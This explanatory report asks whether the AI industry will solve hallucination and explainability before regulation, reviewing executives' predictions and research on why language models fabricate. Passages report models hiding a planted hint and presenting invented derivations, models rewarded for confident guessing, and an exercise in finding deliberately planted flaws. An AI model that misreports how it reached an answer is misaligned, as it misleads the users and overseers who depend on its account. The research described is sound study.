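# Can the AI industry be relied on to solve explainability and hallucination before regulation?

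## What are the hallucination and explainability problems, and what would solving them mean?

An artificial intelligence (AI) model hallucinates when it presents a false or unsupported statement as fact. It lacks explainability when nobody can give a true and usable account of why it produced a particular output. AI companies and some policymakers have predicted that the industry will fix both problems within a few years, and some people conclude that lawmakers should wait until it has. Whether that conclusion holds depends a good deal on what counts as a fix.

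Much of the debate concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns the statistical patterns of a very large body of text. In post-training, developers refine the model, often to try to reduce false answers. The finished model produces text piece by piece, choosing at random among the most likely next words, so the same question can get different answers. The model calculates which words are likely using billions of numerical settings, as Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) explain in *Managing explanations*, a paper on AI in finance from the Bank for International Settlements. These settings are determined by training rather than written by programmers.

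Suppose a bank uses an AI model to decide on loans, and the model refuses an applicant. She asks the bank's chatbot why, and it replies that Rule 14 of the national lending code bars loans to anyone who has changed jobs in the past six months. The code contains no such rule, so the chatbot has hallucinated. The applicant still doesn't know why the model refused her, and quite possibly nobody at the bank does either.

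### Hallucination

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary from the company behind ChatGPT, defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Their plausibility is a large part of the problem, since the invented Rule 14 reads just like a real one. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn.

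Those dates were false statements about the world. A model's answer can also depart from a document it was given. For example, the bank might give its chatbot a lending policy that caps an applicant's debts at 40% of income, and the chatbot might tell a customer that the cap is 30%. Anyone with the policy can catch that error by reading it. Rule 14 is harder to catch because the checker has to establish that the rule does not exist.

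Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), who built a set of hallucination tests called *HalluLens*, distinguish hallucination from failures of factuality. In one of their examples, a user supplies a document stating that the 2024 Summer Games took place on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. The researchers count the answer "Paris" as a hallucination because it contradicts the document, even though it is true. In another example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 where the latest Summer Games took place. The researchers count the answer "Tokyo" as a failure of factuality, not a hallucination, because it is out of date but agrees with the training data.

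For regulation, the broader definition of hallucination, which covers any false or unsupported statement, is more useful because an outdated rule misleads a loan applicant as badly as an invented one. The narrower definitions still matter for reading statistics. A hallucination rate measures how often a model states something false, and tests differ in what they count and what they divide by. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that comparing results across such tests partly means comparing definitions.

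### Explainability

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found no commonly agreed definition of explainability. They use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how its inner workings led there, and they note that NIST, the US standards agency, uses the two words the other way round. Asking who wants the explanation, and for what purpose, is more useful than debating the terms.

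An applicant refused a loan wants to know whether the bank made a mistake and what she could change. One sentence might be enough. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote an example in which the applicant is told she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. A regulator or a court has to decide whether the bank obeyed the law across thousands of applicants, so it needs evidence it can check and somebody to hold responsible. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that regulation assumes a regulated firm can foresee its risks and explain its failures. A bank that buys its model from another company may be unable to do either. A developer looking for faults wants to know which data or which part of the model led to the bad result, in technical detail that would baffle the applicant.

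Current practice seems to suit these groups unequally. For *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 400 people about generative AI, which produces text or images. Only 28% of the 250 ordinary users thought that present transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of the 94 people who build AI products and 49% of the 56 policymakers. These figures are only a rough guide to how well explanations serve each group, because transparency is wider than explainability (it includes privacy policies and labels on AI-made content) and the researchers recruited through an online panel and their own contacts. The gap is still plausible, since the people who build AI products are unlikely to be the ones served worst.

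An explanation of a model's decision can come from four sources. The simplest is a model that a person can read from input to output. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) compares such a model with COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict re-arrest from more than 130 factors. The readable model has three rules, uses only age and past crimes, and is about as accurate. If the bank's model were of this kind, the model itself would be the explanation. Rudin argues that many high-stakes decisions need nothing more complicated. That advice is practical for a bank scoring loans, but not for the maker of a chatbot with billions of parameters.

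When nobody can read the model, the bank can use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the decision. One such method, LIME, reruns the model many times with slightly altered applicant details and fits a simpler model to the results. Another, SHAP, assigns each factor a share of the outcome. Rudin objects that such an explanation can match the model's outputs and still get its reasons wrong. Her example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in American data. A post-hoc method could reproduce most of its predictions with a rule about race, even though the model never used race. The £45,000 sentence avoids part of this objection because the bank can verify it by rerunning the model with the higher income, but it doesn't explain how the model reached its decision.

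Interpretability research studies a model's internal computations. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mentions researchers' finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59 by combining something like a lookup table for rough sums with a separate calculation. Developers can use findings like this, but a loan applicant mostly can't.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Barez and colleagues mainly warn against taking it at face value, even though it looks like the best explanation of all because it is in plain language and already there. In one experiment they describe, researchers slipped an answer into the question and checked whether the models acknowledged it in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Otherwise, the models tended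 to write a derivation as if they had worked out the answer themselves. Both models date from early 2025. Barez and colleagues accept that a chain of thought can leave things out and still be informative, and they want people to keep using it, but not to treat it as sufficient evidence of how the model reached its answer.

A sound method does not guarantee a useful explanation, either. *GFGE* (2026), a proposed framework for explanation methods, notes that neither a transparent model nor a plausible post-hoc account automatically meets the recipient's need. A printout of the bank's decision rules might satisfy an auditor but leave the applicant still confused.

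### Fixing one fault leaves the other

If engineers stopped the chatbot from hallucinating but left the loan model unchanged, an applicant who asked why the bank refused her would get a truthful answer. The chatbot would say that the model turned down her application and that the chatbot has no information about the reason. It would no longer mislead her, but she still could not contest the decision.

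Suppose instead that the bank replaces its loan model with a readable one, and staff can see that it refused the loan because debts were 45% of income, above the 40% cap. The chatbot is a separate system and may still cite the false Rule 14. Even a complete understanding of the chatbot's internals would only show engineers how the false rule arose, which would help them fix the problem but would not fix it.

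Hallucination and poor explainability make each other worse. Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026), in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, argues that fabricated material obscures the reasoning behind an output, while fluent prose discourages professionals from checking it. In one of her cases, a federal judge in New Jersey withdrew an entire opinion in July 2025 because it contained fabricated quotations and misdescribed rulings. Rule 14 does similar harm by taking the place of a real explanation. An applicant who receives a false explanation may give up, whereas one who receives none will probably keep asking.

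### What would count as solved

In June 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience in New Delhi that hallucination would be in "a much, much better place" within a year and a half or two years. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said, "This isn't fixable." O'Brien (2023) reported both remarks for the Associated Press in *Tech experts are starting to doubt...*. The two views may be compatible, since Altman did not promise zero errors and Bender allowed that developers might tune models to be right more often. Neither specified what error rate would be acceptable.

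The strictest standard is a model that is never wrong. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model could meet it by always answering "I don't know", so the standard must also require useful answers. OpenAI accepts that accuracy, the share of all questions a model answers correctly, will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone can determine. A lawmaker who waits for a model that answers every question correctly will therefore never get one.

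A more forgiving standard is that a model be wrong less often than a professional, such as a loan officer, who also misremembers rules. The comparison is sensible, but it requires measuring how often loan officers are wrong, and an average error rate can hide a change in the kind of mistake. Bender expected the remaining failures to occur where readers would find them hardest to notice. A chatbot can also repeat the same error to every customer, while one loan officer's error tends to stay in one branch.

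"Solved" could also mean that a model reliably declines to answer when it lacks the necessary knowledge, which researchers call abstention. This depends on calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. OpenAI has published figures for two of its smaller models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. It gave about a third as many wrong answers as the older model, with a similar number of correct ones. The improvement is smaller when only attempted questions are counted. The newer model got 54% of those wrong, against 76% for the older one, so it has made progress but is still far from abstaining reliably.

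OpenAI maintains that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain from answering. By that standard, a company could truthfully say it had solved hallucination even if its model failed to answer many of its customers' questions. People who agree on every measurement could therefore disagree about whether the problem has been solved, and so about whether there is anything left to regulate.

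Explainability has the same difficulty, and what counts as an adequate explanation also depends on the audience. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues remark that a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may have to accept the answer "yes, to a certain extent", with the threshold depending on the context. Explaining a decision as well as a loan officer would is a fairly modest goal, since people also rationalise their decisions afterwards. Producing a full and faithful trace of the model's computation is far more ambitious.

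### The argument for waiting

Some opponents of early regulation make arguments that could hold even if hallucination never improved. Bolt (2026), for example, argues in *AI Regulation Has a Fundamental Problem*, a column on the conservative site Townhall, that AI policy should follow practical effects instead of predictions. The argument that lawmakers should wait because the industry will fix hallucination and explainability is easier to refute, because it depends on four claims all being true: that a fix is possible, that it will come soon, that companies will build and deploy it unprompted, and that it will remove the need for rules.

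Any of these four claims can fail while the others hold. A fix might be possible but take fifteen years, during which the bank would keep refusing loans. It might exist in a laboratory but never reach the bank's chatbot, because customers dislike a chatbot that often says it doesn't know. Even a perfect fix, which would let the bank explain clearly why it refuses people, would not settle whether that reason is lawful. Someone who puts each claim at 80%, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the whole argument at about 41%. A low figure would show that this argument against regulation is weak, but not that any particular rule is good.

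"Rules" also covers several instruments. An advance rule is a legal duty that applies before any harm occurs, such as a duty to test a system or disclose its limits. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which Reed and colleagues cite, in effect includes a driving test for self-driving vehicles. A technology-forcing rule goes further and requires a result that existing technology cannot deliver. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has occurred. Self-regulation means that companies set and enforce their own standards without being legally required to.

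A legislature can delay one of these while another goes ahead. Cai reports in *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* that courts in China, Germany and the United States are already deciding who bears responsibility for hallucinations. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) supports both liability and regulation, and objects to people on what he calls the technolibertarian right who endorse liability and then use it as an argument against regulation. For the loan applicant, an advance rule could have made the bank test its chatbot before she used it, while liability might get her compensation afterwards, provided she finds out that Rule 14 does not exist.

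## When did companies say these problems would be solved, and what happened?

Technology executives have been predicting since 2023 when hallucination will end. It has persisted past every deadline so far, though one prediction was loose enough to count as partly met. Dated predictions about explainability are rarer. The best known is a goal for 2027 set by the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude.

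### Hallucination: the predictions of 2023

In April 2023 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that "no one in the field has yet solved the hallucination problems". As Daniel reported in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says 'hallucination problems' still plague A.I. tech* (2023), Google's chatbot Bard had just recommended *The Inflation Wars: A Modern History*, a nonexistent book that it attributed to Peter Temin, a real economist at MIT. Pichai said that whether anyone would ever solve the problem was a matter of "intense debate", but he expected his team to make progress. He gave no deadline, so that forecast would be almost impossible to prove wrong. On explainability, he admitted that engineers could not quite tell why a chatbot gave a particular answer or got it wrong.

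Two months later in New Delhi, Sam Altman made a bolder prediction. Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist who uses AI to invent recipes, was worried that one made-up ingredient could ruin a dish. Altman replied that the problem would be in a "much, much better place" within a year and a half or two years, and that by then "we won't still talk about these", O'Brien reported. That put his deadline between about December 2024 and June 2025.

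The second half of Altman's prediction failed, as people were still talking about hallucinations in June 2025. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) listed several fresh cases, including a US health department report that cited non-existent studies and a *Chicago Sun-Times* supplement that credited real authors with invented books. A database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 30 legal decisions for May 2025 alone in cases where lawyers had relied on hallucinated material. These examples don't show that the models had got worse, since such cases can multiply simply because more people use chatbots.

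The first half is harder to score because Altman named no baseline. When his deadline passed, people still disagreed about whether hallucination rates were rising or falling. The *New York Times* had suggested that they were rising as models got smarter. Tim Sanders, an executive at the software marketplace G2, rejected this but still expected models built for long reasoning to hallucinate more, because they make more guesses. The large drop in wrong answers that OpenAI measured on SimpleQA came with a model released in August 2025, about two months after the deadline, so "partly met" is a fairly generous verdict.

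Emily Bender objected at the time that hallucination is not fixable. Nobody has fixed it so far, but later evidence weakens her reasoning. She told O'Brien that language models "only ever make things up" and that their correct statements are correct by chance. Taken literally, that would mean a model that declined half the questions on a test would lose about half its correct answers. OpenAI's newer model declined about half of the SimpleQA questions, yet it got almost as many right as the older one, which declined hardly any. The two models differ in other ways, but the newer one evidently had some information about which answers it was likely to get wrong. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, was also less optimistic than Altman, telling O'Brien that there would be "some rate" at which a model predicts the next word inaccurately.

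In June 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, posted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Crovitz, in *AI gets accurate*, recounts the argument that followed. Gary Marcus, a scientist and longtime critic of the industry, offered to bet $25,000 against the prediction. Sridhar Ramaswamy, a former Google executive, asked for supporting papers and pointed out that models learn from an internet full of false claims. Marcus then reported that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" to mean that a model would still go wrong 20% of the time.

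That definition comes from Suleyman's opponent, but if it is accurate, it changes the prediction a great deal. A bank's chatbot that answered 1,000 customers a day and met the 20% standard would mislead 200 of them every day, and few of them would say the problem had been largely eliminated. In the ordinary sense of the words, Suleyman's prediction was wrong. At the 20% threshold, the result depends on the questions. OpenAI's newer small model would have failed on SimpleQA in August 2025, with 26% of answers wrong, but SimpleQA is deliberately hard, and the model might have passed on easier questions. Suleyman later made a much safer forecast for 2025 in *Agents of action*, that AI would be "way smarter and more accurate".

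The shortest deadline is also the least well documented. According to The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), Marcus recalled that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman offered in 2023 to bet him any amount that hallucinations would go away in three months. Marcus says he proposed $100,000 and Hoffman declined. If Hoffman did make the prediction, he was wrong, but the account comes from Marcus, who would have taken the other side of the bet.

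### Hallucination: the predictions of 2024 and after

In March 2024, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, proposed a way to solve hallucination but did not say when it would be solved. He said a model should "do research first" and then choose the best answer. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2024) connected this to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up relevant documents and uses them to write its answer. For a bank, that would mean making the chatbot fetch the lending code before it cites Rule 14. Axios reported that the technique produces more accurate answers, but it had not ended hallucination by mid-2025. Amazon's cloud business was then advertising a separate filter that it said could catch over 75% of hallucinated responses, which means up to a quarter could still reach customers.

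TechPowerUp contrasted Huang's optimism with the views of Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta. According to its report, LeCun was disputing Huang's claim that human-level general AI was five years away, not a forecast about hallucination.

Huang then lengthened his own timetable, and later said the problem was already solved. In November 2024 he told an audience in Hong Kong that the industry would need several more years, as Rusanov reported in *NVIDIA CEO tells when AI will stop «hallucinating»* (2024). ITdaily's *Jensen Huang* adds that he thought a solution would take far more computing power, which Nvidia sells. Early in 2026 he told CNBC that AI was "no longer hallucinating". The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI no longer hallucinates, apparently hallucinating himself* allowed that he may have meant "rarely", but called the claim as stated untrue. It also suggested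 a sensible test, which is whether a law firm could send out a model's advice without a lawyer checking it, and whether a hospital could rely on its diagnoses without a doctor.

Raza Habib, who ran the London start-up Humanloop, gave the shortest well-documented deadline. On 16 April 2024 he told a conference that hallucination would be solved "within a year". Unlike most forecasters, he gave a technical reason, which Royle reported in *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says* (2024). Habib said that models are surprisingly well calibrated after pretraining, but that training them on human preferences undoes this. Since the knowledge is already there, he argued, developers only have to preserve it.

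Habib's deadline fell in April 2025, the month OpenAI released o4-mini. That model, the older one in OpenAI's comparison, rarely abstained when uncertain. The newer model abstained more often, which fits Habib's diagnosis, but it still got more than half of its attempted answers wrong. Habib had no frontier model of his own and was predicting what much larger companies would do. He also said hallucination did not have to be solved for AI to be useful.

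### Interpretability: Anthropic's goal for 2027

In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which set a company goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". Separately, he made a personal bet that within five to ten years interpretability would become an "MRI for AI", a reliable way to diagnose faults in even very advanced models.

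Amodei acknowledged that much work remained. Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million features, internal patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, in a medium-sized model called Claude 3 Sonnet. He thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, so they had found perhaps 3% of Sonnet's features. They had also traced some circuits, the chains of features that lead to an answer. In one circuit, a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas activates a feature for Dallas, then one for Texas, then one for Austin. The researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and expected there to be millions.

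Amodei's best evidence for the 2027 goal is an experiment in which one team deliberately planted a flaw in a model and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with interpretability tools, but a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by accident in training. A fair test of the goal would repeat this across many models and many kinds of flaw, count the false alarms, and check how much the tools find that ordinary testing misses. Amodei did not define "reliably" or "most". "By 2027" is also ambiguous, so as of December 2026 the deadline is either weeks or about a year away.

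Even complete success would help developers more than loan applicants. Amodei does mention mortgages, but as a market where AI can't be used while it is opaque, because the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions. He hopes better interpretability will give Anthropic a commercial advantage there.

Some critics doubt that interpretability research will ever catch up. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that the field is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is a guess, as the hundredfold range suggests. They support the research and would like it to have a billion dollars, but they expect each new generation of models to add complexity faster than researchers can untangle it.

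| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Fair test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pichai, April 2023 | Unsolved, but his team will make progress | None | Any measured improvement at Google | True when he said it; no deadline to miss |
| Altman, June 2023 | "Much, much better", and no longer a topic | December 2024 to June 2025 | Fewer errors than in mid-2023, and little public concern | Partly met, at best |
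| Suleyman, June 2023 | "Largely eliminated by 2025" | End of 2025 at the latest | False answers are rare in ordinary use | Missed |
| Hoffman, 2023 (as Marcus recalls) | Gone in three months | Early 2024 at the latest | Leading chatbots stop making things up | Missed |
| Huang, March 2024 | Solvable if AI researches before it answers | None | Models with search stop making things up | Partly met: research helps, errors remain |
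| Habib, April 2024 | Solved "within a year" | April 2025 | Confidence matches accuracy in finished models | Missed |
| Huang, November 2024 | Several more years | About 2027 or later | Leading chatbots stop making things up | Not yet due |
| Huang, early 2026 | "No longer hallucinating" | Immediate | Professionals can stop checking the output | Missed |
| Amodei, April 2025 (goal) | Interpretability detects most model problems | 2027 | Auditors find most hidden flaws with it | Not yet due |
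| Amodei, April 2025 (bet) | An "MRI for AI" | 2030 to 2035 | The same, on the most advanced models | Not yet due |

### Who has used a fix as a reason to delay rules?

There are few clear records of a legislator, official or lobbyist asking to delay regulation because a fix was on its way, though many people have predicted a fix and many have opposed early regulation.

The closest example is a claim that the explainability problem had already been solved. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US President, and later the UK Parliament, that although people calling for AI safety guidelines often point to the "black box" nature of AI models, "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, made the same claim to a US Senate forum. In its *written evidence on Large Language Models* to a House of Lords committee, the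 firm also warned that "overbearing regulations" risked handing Western leadership in AI to China.

The claim about the black box was false. If Anyone Builds It reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said almost any machine learning researcher should have known this. Casado later conceded the point when pressed. John Carmack, a programmer who had signed the statement, said he hadn't proofread it and called the claim "clearly incorrect". LeCun, who is known for doubting the industry's forecasts, had also signed. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government.

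In late 2024, more than a year after the firm told the President that the black box problem had been solved, explaining a single arithmetic error in a model was still notable. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, investigated why a small model answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. They found strong activity in parts of the model associated with dates and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When they suppressed that activity, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky praised the work because he had never before seen anyone trace and repair an error inside a language model in this way.

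Crovitz comes closer to using an expected fix as a reason to hold off on regulation. He predicted that models would begin to stop making things up in 2024, and he thought that reducing falsehoods would let companies "avoid the alternative of regulation or legal liability". But he was a commentator with a commercial interest, since his company, NewsGuard, licenses ratings of news sources to Microsoft for use in its chatbot. He also did not ask lawmakers to wait. Marcus drew the opposite lesson from the same exchange with Suleyman, saying that if a 20% error rate was the best the industry could manage, the law should hold companies responsible for every error.

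Politicians who urged caution mostly gave other reasons, which are not weakened by Suleyman's and Habib's missed deadlines. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman with a master's degree in AI, told Fox News in spring 2023 that Congress first had to decide which bad outcomes it wanted to prevent. That June, Senator Ted Cruz said Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing in this area", as quoted in Nextgov's *Congress 'doesn't know what the hell it's doing' in AI regulation* (2023). By September 2025, his case for a light touch rested on outperforming China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Key GOP Senator Opens AI Regulation Debate Urging a Light Touch* (2025). *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas* (2023) praised a "measured approach" built on NIST's risk framework. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce told a House hearing that lawmakers "should not be in a rush to regulate"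 and complained about a patchwork of conflicting laws, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*.

At the same hearing, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, opposed a moratorium on state AI laws and said the industry had "fooled us once". The failure to solve explainability can also be a reason for more scrutiny. MIT News reported that Aleksander Mądry, an MIT computing professor, told a congressional panel in March 2023 that government should question companies about the explainability of their algorithms and not leave AI's future to Big Tech.

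Nor do people who predict a fix necessarily want lawmakers to stay away. Pichai said in his 2023 interview that how society adapts to AI is "not for a company to decide". Habib, a year from his predicted solution, still blamed Air Canada for testing its chatbot too little before it misinformed a passenger about refunds. (The airline says the chatbot predated generative AI.)

In his essay, Amodei argues against a law requiring companies to perform "AI MRI" scans, at least for now, because the technique is so undeveloped that nobody could say what the law should require. He is arguing only for delaying this one rule, and he doesn't base his argument on a promise that the technique will soon be ready. In the same passage, he supports requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Anthropic had already suggested a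 rule of this kind to California.

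## Why do language models make things up, and can it be stopped entirely?

Language models make things up because pretraining teaches them to produce text that resembles their training data, whether or not they have learned the relevant facts, and because later training tends to reward guessing over answering "I don't know." Researchers have proved that no model can answer every possible question correctly, but their proofs don't rule out a model that is rarely wrong, or one that declines to answer instead of guessing.

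### How pretraining produces false statements

Researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech gave the best-known explanation in their 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which they revised for *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They show that a model trained on text with no errors would still write false statements.

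During pretraining, a model learns to match the patterns in its training text. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern predicts a person's birthday. A model trained on thousands of biographies learns that a date comes after "was born on", so it will supply one even for a person whose birthday wasn't in that text.

To make this precise, the researchers compare writing with an easier task, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. If the probability is above a threshold (one divided by the number of possible errors), the model's verdict counts as "valid", and otherwise as "error". A model that does badly on the test must also write falsehoods:

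error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − miscalibration

The error rate is how often the model's own text is false. The misclassification rate is the share of test statements that the model wrongly labels true or false. The formula doubles the misclassification rate because a model that can't tell true statements from false ones gets about half of them wrong on a test with equal numbers of each, but can be wrong nearly all the time when it writes. The ratio of valid statements to possible errors is tiny for a question like a birthday, which has one right answer and 364 wrong ones. Miscalibration is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in total in real text.

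Suppose a model has never seen Kalai's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model in effect classifies every date as an error. It is wrong only about the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 50%. Miscalibration is zero because no date is above the threshold. The error rate must therefore be at least 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%, as expected when 364 of the 365 dates are wrong.

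A model can avoid errors if it is miscalibrated. For example, a model that always writes "I don't know" is never wrong. Real text seldom consists of "I don't know", so this model's miscalibration is close to 1, and the formula's minimum error rate falls to about zero or below. But pretraining pushes miscalibration down, because a model that gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little total probability could improve its training score by rescaling those probabilities.

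### Facts that appear only once

How often a pretrained model will be wrong depends on how many facts are missing from its training text. Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate them from the facts that appear exactly once. If 200 of a birdwatcher's 1,000 sightings are of species seen only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next bird will be a species the birdwatcher hasn't recorded. Similarly, if many facts appear only once in the training text, many similar facts are probably missing from it.

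Kalai and colleagues prove a second bound for arbitrary facts, meaning those that no pattern could help a model to work out. It holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − 2 ÷ (wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − miscalibration

N is the number of training examples and ln is the natural logarithm. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, each question has 364 wrong answers and N is a billion, the two middle terms are each about half a percentage point. A well-calibrated model would then get at least 19% of birthdays wrong. The researchers also prove that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to about 20% in this setting, so the bound is nearly exact.

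This explains why models rarely get national capitals wrong, since every capital appears many times in the training data. But most book and article titles also appear repeatedly, because authors and publishers advertise their work, and invented titles have still been among the most notorious hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suspect that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

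Other errors come from using a model poorly suited to the task. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Language models process text in chunks, here D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out in its chain of thought before answering, gets it right. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text. Some questions, such as what an encrypted message says, are too hard for any computer.

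### Why later training leaves models guessing

Post-training should turn a model that completes text into one that doesn't assert falsehoods, and several methods do reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that progress is slower than it could be because developers judge models by tests that give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Suppose a model is 60% sure of an answer. Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess is worth 0.6 points on average and abstaining is worth 0, so the model should guess. It should guess even if it is only 1% sure. Now suppose that a wrong answer costs 3 points. The model gains 1 point 60% of the time and loses 3 points 40% of the time, so a guess is worth 0.6 − 1.2, or −0.6. Abstaining is still worth 0, so it wins. In general, if a wrong answer costs L points, a model should answer only when its confidence is above L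 ÷ (1 + L). A penalty of 1 sets the bar at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. (The 2025 preprint pairs 75% with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

How a test is graded can change which model ranks higher. In OpenAI's SimpleQA figures, o4-mini is slightly more accurate than its successor. But if each wrong answer loses a point, o4-mini scores −51 out of 100 and its successor scores −4.

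Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined give no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, may still score abstaining below hallucinating. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points out of 10 to a response that doesn't help the user, which would probably include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair response that contains hallucinations.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess in an exam and hold back elsewhere. When they tested GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA without a stated penalty, it got 21% of the questions wrong and declined to answer 63%. When they told it that it would lose nothing by guessing, it got 77% wrong and declined fewer than 2%. The same model's hallucination rate can therefore vary widely with its instructions.

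They also tested a simple remedy on four leading models from late 2025 or earlier. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%, but its correct answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy. Once the questions stated how much an abstention was worth, the remedy improved the scores of all four models.

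The arithmetic of grading is hard to dispute, but it is less certain that tests are the main reason models still guess. Three of the preprint's four authors worked at OpenAI, and the preprint puts much of the blame on tests, many of which other people wrote. But companies choose which scores to pursue, and any of them could penalise wrong answers in its own training. OpenAI's newer model abstained far more than its predecessor while most public tests still rewarded guessing, so a developer evidently doesn't have to wait for the tests to change.

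### Must a calibrated model hallucinate?

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version of the result about facts seen once. One of their examples is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. If half of such posts appear only once in the training text, about half of the ones a calibrated model writes will be false.

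The paper states that its result does not mean hallucination is inevitable, although its title suggests that every good model must hallucinate. The result applies to pretrained models that write without a question to answer. The paper also uses "calibrated" to describe a model that makes each kind of statement about as often as it appears in real text, while the word usually refers to the model's confidence.

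The model that gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365 is calibrated in both senses. Its low confidence is accurate, and it hallucinates only if it states a date anyway. Post-training can teach it to say "I don't know" far more often than people do in ordinary writing. It is then no longer calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, but it makes good use of its calibration in the usual sense. Raza Habib's plan to end hallucination by preserving what models learn in pretraining was therefore incomplete, because the model also has to act on its uncertainty.

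Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that appear repeatedly in its training data, or about facts that follow rules, such as arithmetic. The same goes for facts in a document that the user supplies, because software can compare the answer with the document and discard mistakes. If the bank's chatbot is given the lending policy and still misstates the debt cap, this theorem doesn't explain the error.

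Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration is not enough to stop a model from hallucinating. In their analysis, hallucination depends on how often a model makes statements that were not in its training data, which they call innovation. A model can avoid hallucinating by never innovating, but if it does innovate, it will almost certainly hallucinate. Without a further assumption, Kalai and Vempala's bound could weaken as the training data grew, which left some hope that enough data would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava prove without that assumption that more data alone will not stop a model from hallucinating if it keeps innovating.

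Their result depends on two strong simplifications. First, they define a "fact" as whatever the source of the training data contains, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it writes something that Wikipedia lacks, even if it is true. Second, they assume that a model can't tell which statements missing from its training data are more likely to be true. This is roughly right for strangers' birthdays but wrong for arithmetic, because a model that has learned to add can correctly state a sum it has never seen.

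### The proof that no model can always be right

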